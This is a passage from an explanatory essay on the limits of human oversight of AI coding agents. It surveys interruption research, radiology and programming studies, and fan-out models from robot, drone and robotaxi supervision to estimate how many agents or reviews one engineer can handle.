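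Students were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. On the step right after the interruption, they chose the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent on later steps. Even typing two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, raised the rate from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. Interruptions had no detectable effect on how accurately students carried out the step they chose.

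Fading over time can't fully explain this, because the shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step normally helps the next come to mind, and that an interruption removes this help. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the model, in which people recall the last step they did and then look up what follows it. During an interruption, the memory of the latest step fades faster than memories of earlier steps and stands out less, so a person may pick an earlier step by mistake and repeat work.

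After interruptions, the students repeated a step somewhat more often than they skipped one, though the difference was clear only after the longer interruptions. For a reviewer, repeating a check wastes time, but skipping one leaves part of the output unexamined. The error rate in the experiment returned to normal on the next step partly because the researchers judged each step against the one before it. A student who skipped a step and carried on from there was counted as making only one error, even though the skipped step was never done.

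The effect of an interruption depends on the task. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reports that interruptions slowed people down without producing more errors when the series had only three or four steps. A short series probably makes it easier to keep one's place. A reviewer with a long list of things to check would be more like the students working through UNRAVEL.

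Those students barely paused before making errors. After the longer interruptions, their first correct response took 3.04 seconds, compared with 2.73 seconds on later steps, and after the shorter ones there was no reliable delay. A short resumption lag can therefore mean either that someone remembers exactly where they were or that they acted on the first step that came to mind.

*Recovering from an interruption* (2013) directly tested whether people are more accurate when they resume a task more slowly. Participants did a routine data-entry task with steps in a fixed order, and were interrupted with mental arithmetic. In one experiment, the researchers varied how much time participants would lose by making an error. When they stood to lose more time, they resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. In the other experiment, the system locked participants out for ten seconds after the arithmetic,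 and they made significantly fewer errors on resuming.

The lockout is the stronger evidence because it acted only on the moment of return, whereas people may be more careful throughout a task when an error has serious consequences. In review, ten returns a day would add only 100 seconds of lockout in all. But an engineer who spends the ten seconds looking at another agent's window would gain little. The result also counts against Superset's test for new features, because people may need some of the time those features save to find their place.

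### The cost of switching between tasks

Some of the delay on resuming comes from switching tasks, not from recovering a suspended goal. In task-switching experiments, people alternate between simple judgements, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than five. They respond more slowly just after a switch, typically by a fraction of a second, even though they have no half-finished work to remember. *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions* (Couffe and Michael, 2017) describes resumption lag as the delay from switching plus the time needed to reactivate the earlier task.

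Resuming an interrupted task slows people for longer than switching tasks does. In the switching experiments that Altmann and Trafton use for comparison, people returned to normal speed by the second response, while interrupted players of the tank game took about ten. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi, and found that the longer a goal had been out of use, the longer people took to retrieve it. Switching alone doesn't explain this, since people make the same switch after a long interruption as after a short one.

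The number of switches in a day is a poor measure of how much time an overseer loses to interruptions. An engineer who finishes one pull request before opening the next loses only the time it takes to switch. The same is roughly true of someone approving a series of requests, as long as each one includes everything needed to judge it. An engineer who leaves a pull request half-read also has to spend time recovering what they were thinking.

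### From step-by-step tasks to review

If the delays measured in the laboratory were the same in review, they would take up little of an overseer's attention. Resuming work ten times a day, at five seconds each time, would take less than a minute. Longer interruptions do not help explain delays of several minutes either. The curve that Monk and colleagues fitted predicts a lag of only 2.3 seconds after a 15-minute interruption, though this is far beyond the range of their data, and they draw no conclusions about interruptions of more than a minute.

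If reviewers lose minutes, they probably lose most of them by re-reading and working things out again. Suppose the engineer has read 200 lines of a 400-line pull request. If they remember what those lines do, recovery may take seconds. Re-reading them all would take five to ten minutes at the 20 to 40 lines a minute that Long and colleagues cite for concentrated reading. If the engineer had forgotten only a fifth of the lines and knew which ones, re-reading those would take one or two minutes. The laboratory tasks can't show where in this range real reviewers fall, because their participants had very little to re-read. Studies of interrupted radiologists and programmers give better evidence.

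Review also lacks the fixed order that made errors easy to count. When the engineer returns to the front-end pull request, the screen still shows where they stopped reading, but not that they meant to check how the server reads dates. The form that prompted this check may now be 40 lines further up. They can resume at the right line with no noticeable delay and never make the check. If the UNRAVEL results carry over, they will judge the next line as well as ever, so they won't notice while reading that they missed something. The review may then look complete without being a meaningful examination.

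An experiment on choosing between gambles is somewhat closer to review, because participants had to gather information before making a judgement. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interruptions did not reduce the overall quality of their choices. Participants seemed to remember some of what they had learned before the interruption and combine it with what they learned afterwards. This is a reason to doubt that every interruption destroys a reviewer's understanding. But people can often choose well between gambles with only part of the information, while a reviewer may miss a fault because they have forgotten one detail.

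Couffe and Michael describe a proposal that interruptions also narrow people's attention. This can help with a simple task, where there is little to take in, but can make people miss crucial information in a complex one. They also cite work in which interruptions sped up boring or repetitive tasks but not complex ones. A reviewer checking that 50 files have the same new heading might therefore lose little from an interruption that would badly disrupt someone tracing a fault through several parts of a program.

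Experience probably also affects how long it takes to resume a task. Altmann and Trafton connect their account of recovery with research on experts, who can attach intermediate results to a rich network of existing knowledge. An engineer reviewing a familiar part of the system would have more of these connections to help them resume than one reviewing agent-written code they had never seen before. The students in these experiments had only brief training, so their results could overstate how long experts take to resume familiar work.

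Monitoring is also hard to resume because the situation changes while the person is away. Labonté and Vachon asked participants to track certain moving dots among identical ones. During interruptions of 5, 15 or 30 seconds, the dots were hidden but kept moving. Accuracy fell and resumption lag rose with each increase in length. After 30-second interruptions, participants correctly identified an average of 2.53 target dots, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. Unlike these participants, an engineer returning to a running agent usually has a log to read.

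## What interruptions cost in real review work

Radiologists' work is much closer to the engineer's than the students' tasks in these laboratory experiments were. Radiologists search a finished image for signs of disease or injury, some easy to miss, and write a report that other doctors rely on. Many also have to answer the phone while they read images. Psychologists have interrupted radiologists in experiments, and other researchers have recorded how programmers and office workers return to interrupted tasks. The reported delays range from two seconds to more than 25 minutes, largely because the researchers timed different things.

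### How often the phone rings

Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, cite a workflow study in which radiologists were interrupted every 12.1 minutes on average during working hours. Each interruption took 2.4 minutes to deal with. Most were medical questions from colleagues, but about one in ten had nothing to do with medicine. Another study they cite counted an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift, or one every ten minutes. At many teaching hospitals, a single trainee takes all the calls at night.

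The interruption rate depends on the hospital and on what the observers count. Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, mention a third study that found an interruption every four minutes. In their own experiment, radiologists took seven to nine minutes to read a difficult scan when nobody interrupted them. At one interruption every four minutes, they would rarely finish such a scan without being interrupted.

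At 2.4 minutes each, the 72 night calls would take up nearly three hours of the trainee's shift, even if the trainee could resume reading instantly after every call.

### Interrupting a search

Williams and Drew asked students with no medical training to look for nodules, small lumps that can indicate lung cancer, in chest CT scans. Each scan was a stack of 51 cross-sections, which the students scrolled through with no time limit. In half the scans, ten true-or-false sums interrupted the search after 30 to 60 seconds and took about 38 seconds to answer. The 26 students in the first experiment spent 197 seconds on an interrupted scan, not counting the sums, and 183 seconds on an uninterrupted one, a difference of 8 per cent. They found 70 per cent of the nodules overall, and the interruptions did not significantly change how many they missed.

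The students probably spent the extra 14 seconds going back over parts of the image they had already searched. An eye-tracker showed that after an interruption they resumed in the same quarter of the lung only 23 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce, so they seem not to have remembered where they had been looking. For the next 30 seconds, 45 per cent of their fixations fell on places they had already looked at, compared with 41 per cent at the same point in uninterrupted scans. The difference then disappeared. Students who went back over more of the image in those 30 seconds also tended to lose more time.

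A second experiment with 27 students found a delay of 18 seconds, or 13 per cent. Without one student, the delay was 11 seconds and fell just short of statistical significance. Harder sums, which kept students away for 66 seconds instead of 41, didn't add to the delay, even though longer and more demanding interruptions did slow people down in Monk and colleagues' experiments. Williams and Drew suggest that even the easy sums stopped students from rehearsing their place in the scan, so the harder ones could cause little further disruption.

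Drew and colleagues then tested radiologists, who wore eye-tracking glasses so they could use an ordinary workstation with several screens. Eighteen of them had 45 minutes to work through 11 cases in a reading room. Four of the cases were CT scans with findings that radiologists had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these scans, the phone rang, and in a recorded message a supposed clinician asked for a quick opinion on another patient. The interruption lasted 2.2 minutes on average.

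Radiologists spent 11.1 minutes on the scan interrupted by the first call, compared with 8.8 on a similar scan without a call. Some of the extra 2.3 minutes probably went to listening to the message and finding the second patient's scan rather than to recovery, because the researchers counted the interruption as starting only when the radiologist opened that scan. Yet they timed the second call in the same way and found no delay, with the original scan taking 7.0 minutes with the call and 7.1 without. The radiologists may have been ready for the second call, or they may have hurried.

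Another 16 radiologists, tested at a conference, had to stop and fill in a short questionnaire, and this didn't slow them down either. Drew and colleagues think a phone call about another scan is more disruptive because it involves the same kind of visual work. But the call also took longer, and these experiments can't show whether that explains the difference.

In both groups, radiologists who had just returned to a scan looked more at the screen with their dictated report and less at the images. The unfinished report probably reminded them what they had already checked. Rereading the report is a sensible way to recover, but it leaves less time for the images unless the total time on the case increases.

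The study was too small to show whether this led to more errors. After the first call, radiologists reached the right diagnosis in 8 of 18 interrupted cases and 11 of 18 uninterrupted ones. After the second, the interrupted cases did slightly better. On one scan, of a patient with a broken breastbone, six of the ten radiologists who read it without a call found the fracture, compared with one of the eight who took a call. Five of those eight never looked near the fracture. The researchers noticed this only after going through the results, so it may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if an interruption made people skip a step in their search.

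Wynn and colleagues (2018), in a study summarised by Health Imaging, found stronger evidence of errors. They asked 23 radiologists to judge whether 30 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. Ten X-rays were normal, ten showed an obvious pneumothorax and ten a subtle one. An unrelated 30-second task interrupted three readings of each kind. The interrupted readings took only two seconds longer on average, but accuracy fell by 17 per cent on the subtle cases and rose by 6 per cent on the normal ones.

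This suggests that interrupted radiologists were more inclined to call an X-ray normal, a change that an overall accuracy score can hide. Suppose ten of 100 X-rays show a subtle pneumothorax, the other 90 are normal, and the reported changes are percentage points. If every reading were interrupted, the radiologists would miss about two more of the ten but raise about five fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy would improve even though they missed more pneumothoraces. Similarly, if most changes are sound, an engineer who approves more changes after interruptions will be right more often but will also miss more of the serious faults.

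### Why busier phones can still mean more errors

Drew and colleagues also describe an observational study by Balint and colleagues (2014). On shifts when the reading room received more phone calls, trainees made more diagnoses that other radiologists disagreed with. This seems to conflict with the CT experiments, which found lost time but no clear loss of accuracy.

Time pressure could explain the difference. Williams and Drew's students had no time limit, so they could make up for losing their place by searching again, which would account for the extra 14 seconds they took. A radiologist who forgets just as much but has a queue of patients may have to stop searching at the usual time, leaving some areas unexamined and occasionally missing a diagnosis.

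The experiments could also have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 61 to 56 per cent would take about 1,500 readings with an interruption and 1,500 without, by a standard rule of thumb. Drew and colleagues had 18 of each for the first call. A fall of that size would matter to a hospital that reads thousands of scans a year.

The interruptions in the experiments were also mild, with no more than one per case. Several of the radiologists told Drew and colleagues that it is extremely hard to focus after more than one interruption, and that having to leave the room often makes them restart the case, which nobody did in the experiment.

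The calls may not have caused the errors, though. The phone probably rings more on nights with more patients and more complicated cases, when the trainee would make more mistakes anyway. Counting calls and errors can't rule this out, but a hospital could test whether calls cause errors by diverting them to someone else on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the error rates.

Interruptions therefore probably cause some errors in difficult cases, but nobody yet knows how many per interruption. The evidence for lost time is stronger, though the loss ranged from nothing to about two minutes in the experiments with radiologists.

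### Forgetting, rework and shielded readers

In *Interruption and Forgetting in Knowledge-Intensive Service Environments*, Froehle and White (2014) worked out how such delays affect a whole department. They observed a hospital reading room for a total of 40 hours during its busiest evening periods. Interruptions came every nine minutes on average and lasted 1.8 minutes, and a typical exam took just over five minutes to read. They then simulated the room on a computer, with two radiologists sharing a queue of exams.

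They assumed that an interruption makes a radiologist forget part of what they have learned about a case, so they have to do some of the work again. The formula for the extra work is:

D = α × L × log(I)

D is the extra time in minutes, L is the time already spent on the exam, I is the length of the interruption, and α is the rate of forgetting, from 0 for none to 1 for the highest rate they considered plausible. The logarithm is to base 10. Suppose a radiologist is six minutes into a ten-minute exam when a five-minute interruption begins. If α is 1, D is 6 × log(5), or 4.2 minutes, so the exam takes 14.2 minutes of work instead of ten. They capped D at L because nobody can forget more about a case than they have learned.

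The formula implies that an interruption adds more work late in a review than early, because the reviewer has more to forget. An average interruption halfway through an average exam would add about 40 seconds if α were 1 and 20 seconds if it were 0.5. But the formula can't be right for short interruptions. It predicts no added work after a one-minute interruption, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, whereas Williams and Drew's students lost 14 seconds after only 38 seconds away.

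Froehle and White used the simulation to test a policy they call sequestering, in which one radiologist reads undisturbed and the other takes all the interruptions. The table gives the average time in minutes from when an exam or interruption arrives until a radiologist has finished with it.

| Interruptions | Forgetting rate (α) | Exam, both readers interrupted | Exam, one reader shielded | Interruption, both readers interrupted | Interruption, one reader shielded |
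|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| As observed | 1 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Twice as frequent | 0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Twice as frequent | 1 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Shielding one radiologist from interruptions saves time only if people forget. Otherwise it moves the same amount of work to the other radiologist. With a high rate of forgetting and frequent interruptions, shielding cuts five minutes from the average exam and adds just over a minute to each interruption.

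Whether shielding a reader from interruptions is worthwhile depends on who is waiting. A question from the emergency department may hold up a whole team, so delaying it can do much more harm than delaying a routine exam. At the highest rate of forgetting and the observed rate of interruptions, shielding lowered total costs only if delaying an interruption cost less than about five times as much as delaying an exam. When interruptions came twice as often, the limit was between three and four times. Shielding a reader from only some interruptions never gave the lowest total cost.

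Keeping an agent waiting usually does less harm than keeping an emergency team waiting, so the case for shielding one reviewer from interruptions may be stronger in software. Two engineers could take turns, with one reviewing pull requests while the other answered the agents' questions. If each engineer understood only their own agents' tasks, this would work less well than in the simulation, which assumes that either radiologist can handle any interruption equally well.

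The simulation also shows that the effect of interruptions on capacity depends heavily on spare time. At the observed rate of interruptions, even the highest rate of forgetting added only five minutes to a shift of more than five hours. The two radiologists were busy only about half the time, so they could do most of the extra work in their spare time. The engineer who receives twelve pull requests a day and can meaningfully examine six has no spare time, so every minute of rework reduces the time left for the next review.

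Froehle and White tried five values of α instead of measuring forgetting, and left it to others to find out which value is realistic. Their model also leaves out errors, so it can't represent a radiologist who resumes quickly but misses something.

### Interrupted programmers

*Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024) is the experiment that comes closest to an interrupted code review. In a room set up as an office, 20 computer science students wrote code, answered questions about code and reviewed code. Each task had one to three interruptions. Some were pop-up messages, and others were visits from a student or a professor who was secretly part of the experiment. For the review, students wrote tests for a program of about 250 lines, then accepted or rejected seven small changes, five of which introduced defects.

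Neither pop-ups nor visits had a significant effect of their own on the time spent reviewing, but some combinations did. Among students who saw a pop-up advertising a seminar, those who also had a visitor spent 30 minutes less on the review than those who didn't. Among students without a visitor, those who saw the advertisement spent 26 minutes longer than those who saw a reminder about a survey.

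It seems unlikely that a message of no more than 100 words delayed anyone by 26 minutes. With only 20 students, each combination can have included only a few people, and one or two unusually slow reviewers could produce a gap of that size. These figures also compare one kind of interruption with another rather than with uninterrupted review. Ma and colleagues analysed time and the students' ratings of their own productivity, which can't show whether interruptions led the students to accept more of the defective changes.

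The results for understanding code are a little clearer. On the easiest of three problems, interrupted students took 230 seconds longer, more than twice the usual time. On the hardest, they took only 24 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Couffe and Michael describe the opposite pattern, in which interruptions disrupt complex tasks more than simple ones. This study is too small to reject that pattern, but it is a reason to be less sure of it.

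There is far more data on how programmers resume work after a break. Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 sessions recorded in the code editors of 85 programmers. They treated any gap of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session, and measured how long programmers took to make their first edit in the next one. It took less than a minute in 10 per cent of the sessions with any editing, and more than half an hour in about 30 per cent. Programmers typically looked at several parts of the code before that first edit.

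These delays include more than recovery time. The recordings don't show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or starting a new one, and someone who spends 40 minutes tracing a bug before changing a line is doing useful work. Parnin and Rugaber therefore call their figures an upper bound. The sessions closest to straightforward resumption are those in which the programmer's first edit was in the same method (a block of code) as their last one. In 35 per cent of these sessions, the programmer made that first edit within a minute.

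Parnin's blog post *Programmer Interrupted* turns the upper bound into an estimate. It reports that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after resuming work, and omits the warning about new tasks. It also applies the 10 per cent figure to programmers who were interrupted while editing a method, although in the original paper the figure covers all sessions with editing. The post mentions another common figure, of at least 15 minutes to get back into "the zone", and says that interviews with programmers produced a similar number. The programmers may well be right, but they could be including the interruption itself in the time they remember losing.

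### Where the 23 minutes comes from

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) is a study of 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services to financial firms. Researchers followed each person for about three days and timed what they did to the second. When something external, such as a phone call or a colleague, interrupted a piece of work that the person resumed the same day, the average time before they returned to it was 22 minutes and 37 seconds. With self-interruptions included, the average was 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The first figure is the closest match to the common claim that it takes 23 minutes to recover from an interruption.

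This is how long people were away from the work, and in that time they worked on an average of 2.26 other things. They typically spent about 11 minutes on one thing before moving to another, so 2.26 of them would take about 25 minutes, almost the whole absence. The standard deviation of the absences was nearly 55 minutes, so a few long ones probably raised the average, and most people probably returned sooner.

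The figure also excludes any slow work after the return, because Mark and colleagues recorded when people went back to a task, not when they were working at full speed again. Their interviews show that it could be hard to pick up where one left off. One person sometimes forgot what they had been testing and tested it again. Another did something else for a while until they remembered what they had been working on. Interruptions about the current task bothered people much less, and some found them helpful. An engineer reading a pull request might similarly welcome a message from the agent that wrote it, but not one from an agent working on something else.

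Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, tried to separate the time people spend away from a task from the time they then take to resume it. For two weeks, their software logged what 27 people at Microsoft did on their computers, including how they responded to email and instant-message alerts. People who responded to an email alert were away for nine and a half minutes on average before returning to any application they had left. When they had responded at once, they took another 16 and a half minutes to resume what they had been doing. For instant messages, the two periods were eight and 11 minutes.

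Only part of the second period is recovery time. People often had several applications open for the task they had left, and they moved among these and other windows before settling down. The researchers counted them as having resumed only when they stayed in the original application for more than 15 seconds. Someone who replied to an email, updated a spreadsheet and then went back to a document would appear to have resumed slowly, even if updating the spreadsheet was useful. For email, the two periods add up to 26 minutes, close to the average absence that Mark and colleagues found.

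After 27 per cent of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using. In interviews, they said they sometimes forgot about suspended tasks, and they seemed largely unaware of how much time they spent on alerts and what followed. A reviewer who forgets a half-read pull request for two hours may lose little working time, but the change is delayed and the reviewer has more time to forget what they read.

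Estimates of how much one person can oversee depend heavily on whether they count the time away from a review or only the time needed to get back into it. Suppose the engineer with four good hours a day for review leaves a pull request ten times to deal with other agents. If each departure took 23 minutes from review, the total would be 3 hours and 50 minutes, leaving ten minutes for review. But the engineer would have spent most of that time on other work that somebody had to do. If getting back into the pull request took 2.3 minutes each time, the most it took after the first phone call in Drew and colleagues' experiment, the ten returns would take 23 minutes in total, or just over half of one 40-minute examination.

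## How many processes or cases one person can handle at once

An agent that has stalled or finished produces nothing until the engineer attends to it, so agents lose working time while the engineer is busy with other work. Robotics researchers faced this problem when estimating fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Their first estimates came from a simple ratio, and later estimates that allowed for waiting were lower. Yet one person has supervised about 100 robots in a field exercise, and robotaxi companies employ far fewer remote assistants than they have cars.

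### The original formula

The formula that researchers first proposed for ground robots uses two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to bring its performance back up.

Suppose each of the engineer's agents can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. While the first agent works alone, the engineer has time to help six others before it needs help again. The engineer can therefore supervise seven agents. In general:

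FO = NT/IT + 1

The fan-out (FO) would rise to 13 if either the agents could work alone for an hour or the engineer could help each one in two and a half minutes.

This calculation assumes that the agents are all alike and don't affect one another. It also assumes that the engineer notices every request immediately and never receives two at once.

Neglect time can be hard to measure, because a machine may go wrong without stopping. An aircraft's engine failure is obvious, but a slow drift in its navigation system is harder to notice. Similarly, a coding agent that stops to ask a question clearly needs attention, but one that has misunderstood the task still looks busy after its neglect time is over, because it keeps building on its mistake.

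### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the original formula is too optimistic because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. Other machines have to queue while the operator deals with the first. A machine may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

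FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits four minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to 30/9 + 1, or about 4.3. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, so a real operator may manage fewer agents.

They tested the effect of waiting in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one 30-minute session with seven such events and another with 13. The researchers also gave different people different amounts of help:

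| Level of automation | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also warned of busy periods and suggested changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Once an operator had selected an aircraft with a problem, they took 81.5 seconds on average to send it a solution. Aircraft that had to queue waited 35 seconds on average, while those with a problem the operator had failed to notice waited 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

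With these waits included, the formula's predicted fan-out for the harder session fell by 36 per cent with the superactive software, which did most of the routine work, and by up to 67 per cent at other levels of automation. People with the active software had particular trouble. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule to remove predicted busy periods, and lost track of what the aircraft were doing. A dashboard that warns an engineer about a coming backlog could similarly distract them from an agent that is stuck.

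The size of these falls is uncertain because only three people used each level of automation. Cummings and Mitchell warn that such a small sample limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment didn't directly measure how many a person could handle. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the waits in seconds are a poor guide to other work.

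The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when the operator was doing nothing else but still hadn't responded to it. This definition could include time an operator spent thinking about the problem without touching the controls, and it would leave out problems the operator overlooked while busy with another aircraft.

Cummings and Mitchell also could not measure reorientation time separately. Their software recorded which aircraft an operator was working on, but it couldn't detect when the operator had understood the situation. The 81.5 seconds therefore include an unknown amount of time spent regaining that understanding. Suppose the engineer spends two of the five minutes on each agent remembering what it was doing. If a good summary saved those two minutes, the original formula would give a fan-out of 11 instead of 7.

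*Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, a NASA study by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, gives indirect evidence that reorientation adds to the strain. It used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted two or four of them whenever part of the airspace closed. The time a pilot took to send a drone its first new instruction helped predict how demanding the pilot found the work. That time includes turning attention to the drone, but also choosing a route and, because of pandemic restrictions, telling a researcher which buttons to press.

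### Why an operator needs spare time

The original formula gives the number of machines that would keep the operator busy all the time. Seven agents that each need five minutes in every 35 take up all 35 minutes. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy with tasks for more than 70 per cent of their working time. Seventy per cent of seven agents is 4.9, so by this calculation the engineer could supervise four without exceeding that threshold.

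This is partly because requests arrive at uneven intervals. Two agents may need help at the same moment, and then none may need it for 20 minutes. The busier the engineer is, the more likely a new request is to arrive while they're handling another.

A standard queueing model shows how quickly the waits grow. The figures below use the example's averages, 30 minutes alone and five minutes of help, but both times vary randomly between requests, following an exponential distribution (many short times and a few long ones). The last column uses the resulting wait in the formula with waiting time.

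| Agents | Share of time the engineer is busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0.7 min | 6.3 |
| 4 | 53% | 2.7 min | 4.9 |
| 5 | 64% | 4.1 min | 4.3 |
| 6 | 74% | 5.8 min | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 min | 3.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 17.3 min | 2.3 |

The formula gives a limit above four when a person oversees four agents and below five when they oversee five, so the limit lies between the two. The formula predicts the number of agents from the waiting time, but the waiting time itself depends on that number, so waits measured with two agents will give too high an answer.

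In this model, waits keep getting longer with no sudden change at 70 per cent, so the drop that researchers observed in operators probably has another cause as well. An operator with spare time can notice a machine that is going wrong without raising an alert. In the aircraft experiment, failing to notice problems caused far more delay than queueing did, and the queueing model leaves it out.

The threshold applies better to monitoring than to review. A finished pull request can wait an hour without getting worse, so an engineer who only reviews could read one after another without gaps, at least until they got tired. But an engineer who also has to keep agents on course while they run needs to leave some time free.

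Long waits may also be acceptable if only the amount of work the agents finish matters. In the queueing model, going from seven agents to ten lets the engineer answer 17 per cent more requests an hour, though each request waits more than twice as long. Adding agents never reduces the total because, in the model, the engineer always takes five minutes per request and never makes a mistake. Experiments with people give a less favourable result.

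### Experiments that vary the number of machines

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people direct simulated robots through a maze. The robots had eight minutes to collect as many of 22 objects as possible and get out. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight robots, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

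People collected the most objects with about six robots, but they lost more robots with every increase in team size. Overall scores were best with four to six. Someone with eight robots could have left two outside the maze and scored as well as with six, but only three people held robots back. Most sent too many in and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

People may therefore take on too many machines even when they are free to use fewer. This supports Osmani's worry that engineers won't notice when they have passed their limit, although the players had only a few practice sessions and eight minutes per game. An engineer who runs agents every day has more opportunity to learn, if they eventually find out about the faults they missed.

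People watching self-driving cars seem to have a similar limit. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced drivers watched between three and nine simulated cars on screens. They couldn't control the cars but had to decide whether a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars, taking 13 seconds on average to respond. Performance held steady up to seven cars and fell considerably at nine. With three, some people called for the standby driver too often, perhaps because they had too little to do.

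Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one person can manage varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no universal figure is practical. Their experiments suggest that this number may even depend on how many robots the person was watching a moment earlier. Five should therefore not be taken as a natural limit on human attention.

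In one study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. When a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, they tended to find it as demanding as, or more demanding than, a clip that followed one with the same number of drones. When it had two more, they tended to find it no more demanding, and sometimes less. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more.

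An engineer who closes one of six sessions may likewise get less relief than they expect, at least at first. But the effects were modest and had little influence on accuracy, and we can't tell from seven-second clips how long the strain would last in ordinary work. Software could also spot a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues note that real operators would spend more of their time giving drones tasks and dealing with new problems.

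### One commander and 100 robots

The largest number, 100 robots, comes from OFFSET, a research programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. In the programme's final field exercise, in November 2021, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small ground vehicles and drones as they gathered information, searched buildings and secured a target in a mock town.

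The commander rarely had to handle robots individually. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started parts of it or ordered tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with fresh ones. The display grouped robots carrying out the same tactic, and one view of a mission shows six such groups.

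The commander was supervising tactics and groups more than individual robots. Giving one order to 20 robots takes about as long as giving it to one, so the formula's interaction time is very small per robot. Software also handled many of the problems that would otherwise have needed the commander's attention, which lengthened the robots' neglect time. By this reckoning, the commander's 100 robots are consistent with the maze result, where four to six worked best and each robot needed its own instructions.

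The commanders sometimes had too much to do, but the missions still succeeded. The researchers estimated workload from body measurements, speech and other signals, and classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's article *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commander crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time.

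A swarm can complete its mission without anyone meaningfully examining what each robot did. If three of 20 drones miss something on the side of a building, the others may find it without anyone noticing the failure, but three bad pull requests out of 20 would still end up in the product. The evaluation also covered only two commanders, both trained members of the team that had built the system. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, adding ground robots increased the operator's workload and often reduced overall performance. She noted that drones meet fewer physical obstacles, which may make a large swarm easier to supervise.

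### Robotaxis that ask for help

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though some of the vehicles would have been parked or charging.

When a self-driving car needs help deciding what to do, it sends a question to remote assistants. An available assistant gives advice, which the car can reject. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. Aurora (2026), Waymo, Zoox and four other companies explained how they use remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo wrote that an answer usually arrives within seconds, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an assistant responds.

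One person can handle many cars at once if requests are rare and short. If an assistant spends 30 seconds on each request and each car runs for 21 minutes between requests, the original fan-out formula gives 21/0.5 + 1, or 43 cars. With 42 minutes between requests, it gives 85. These times are only illustrations, because the companies keep the real ones secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

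Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars ask for help. The company provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. An assistant who was busy 70 per cent of the time could answer 84 half-minute requests an hour. Waymo would therefore have enough assistants whether its cars asked for help twice on every ride or once in every 20 rides.

Sharing the work also helps, because any available assistant with the right training can answer the next request, so a car rarely has to wait for one particular person. In a queueing model, 70 people who share a single queue can each be busy 70 per cent of the time with almost no waiting, whereas requests wait for minutes if one person working alone is that busy. Engineers would benefit less from sharing, because someone who hasn't followed an agent's task needs time to learn what it is about.

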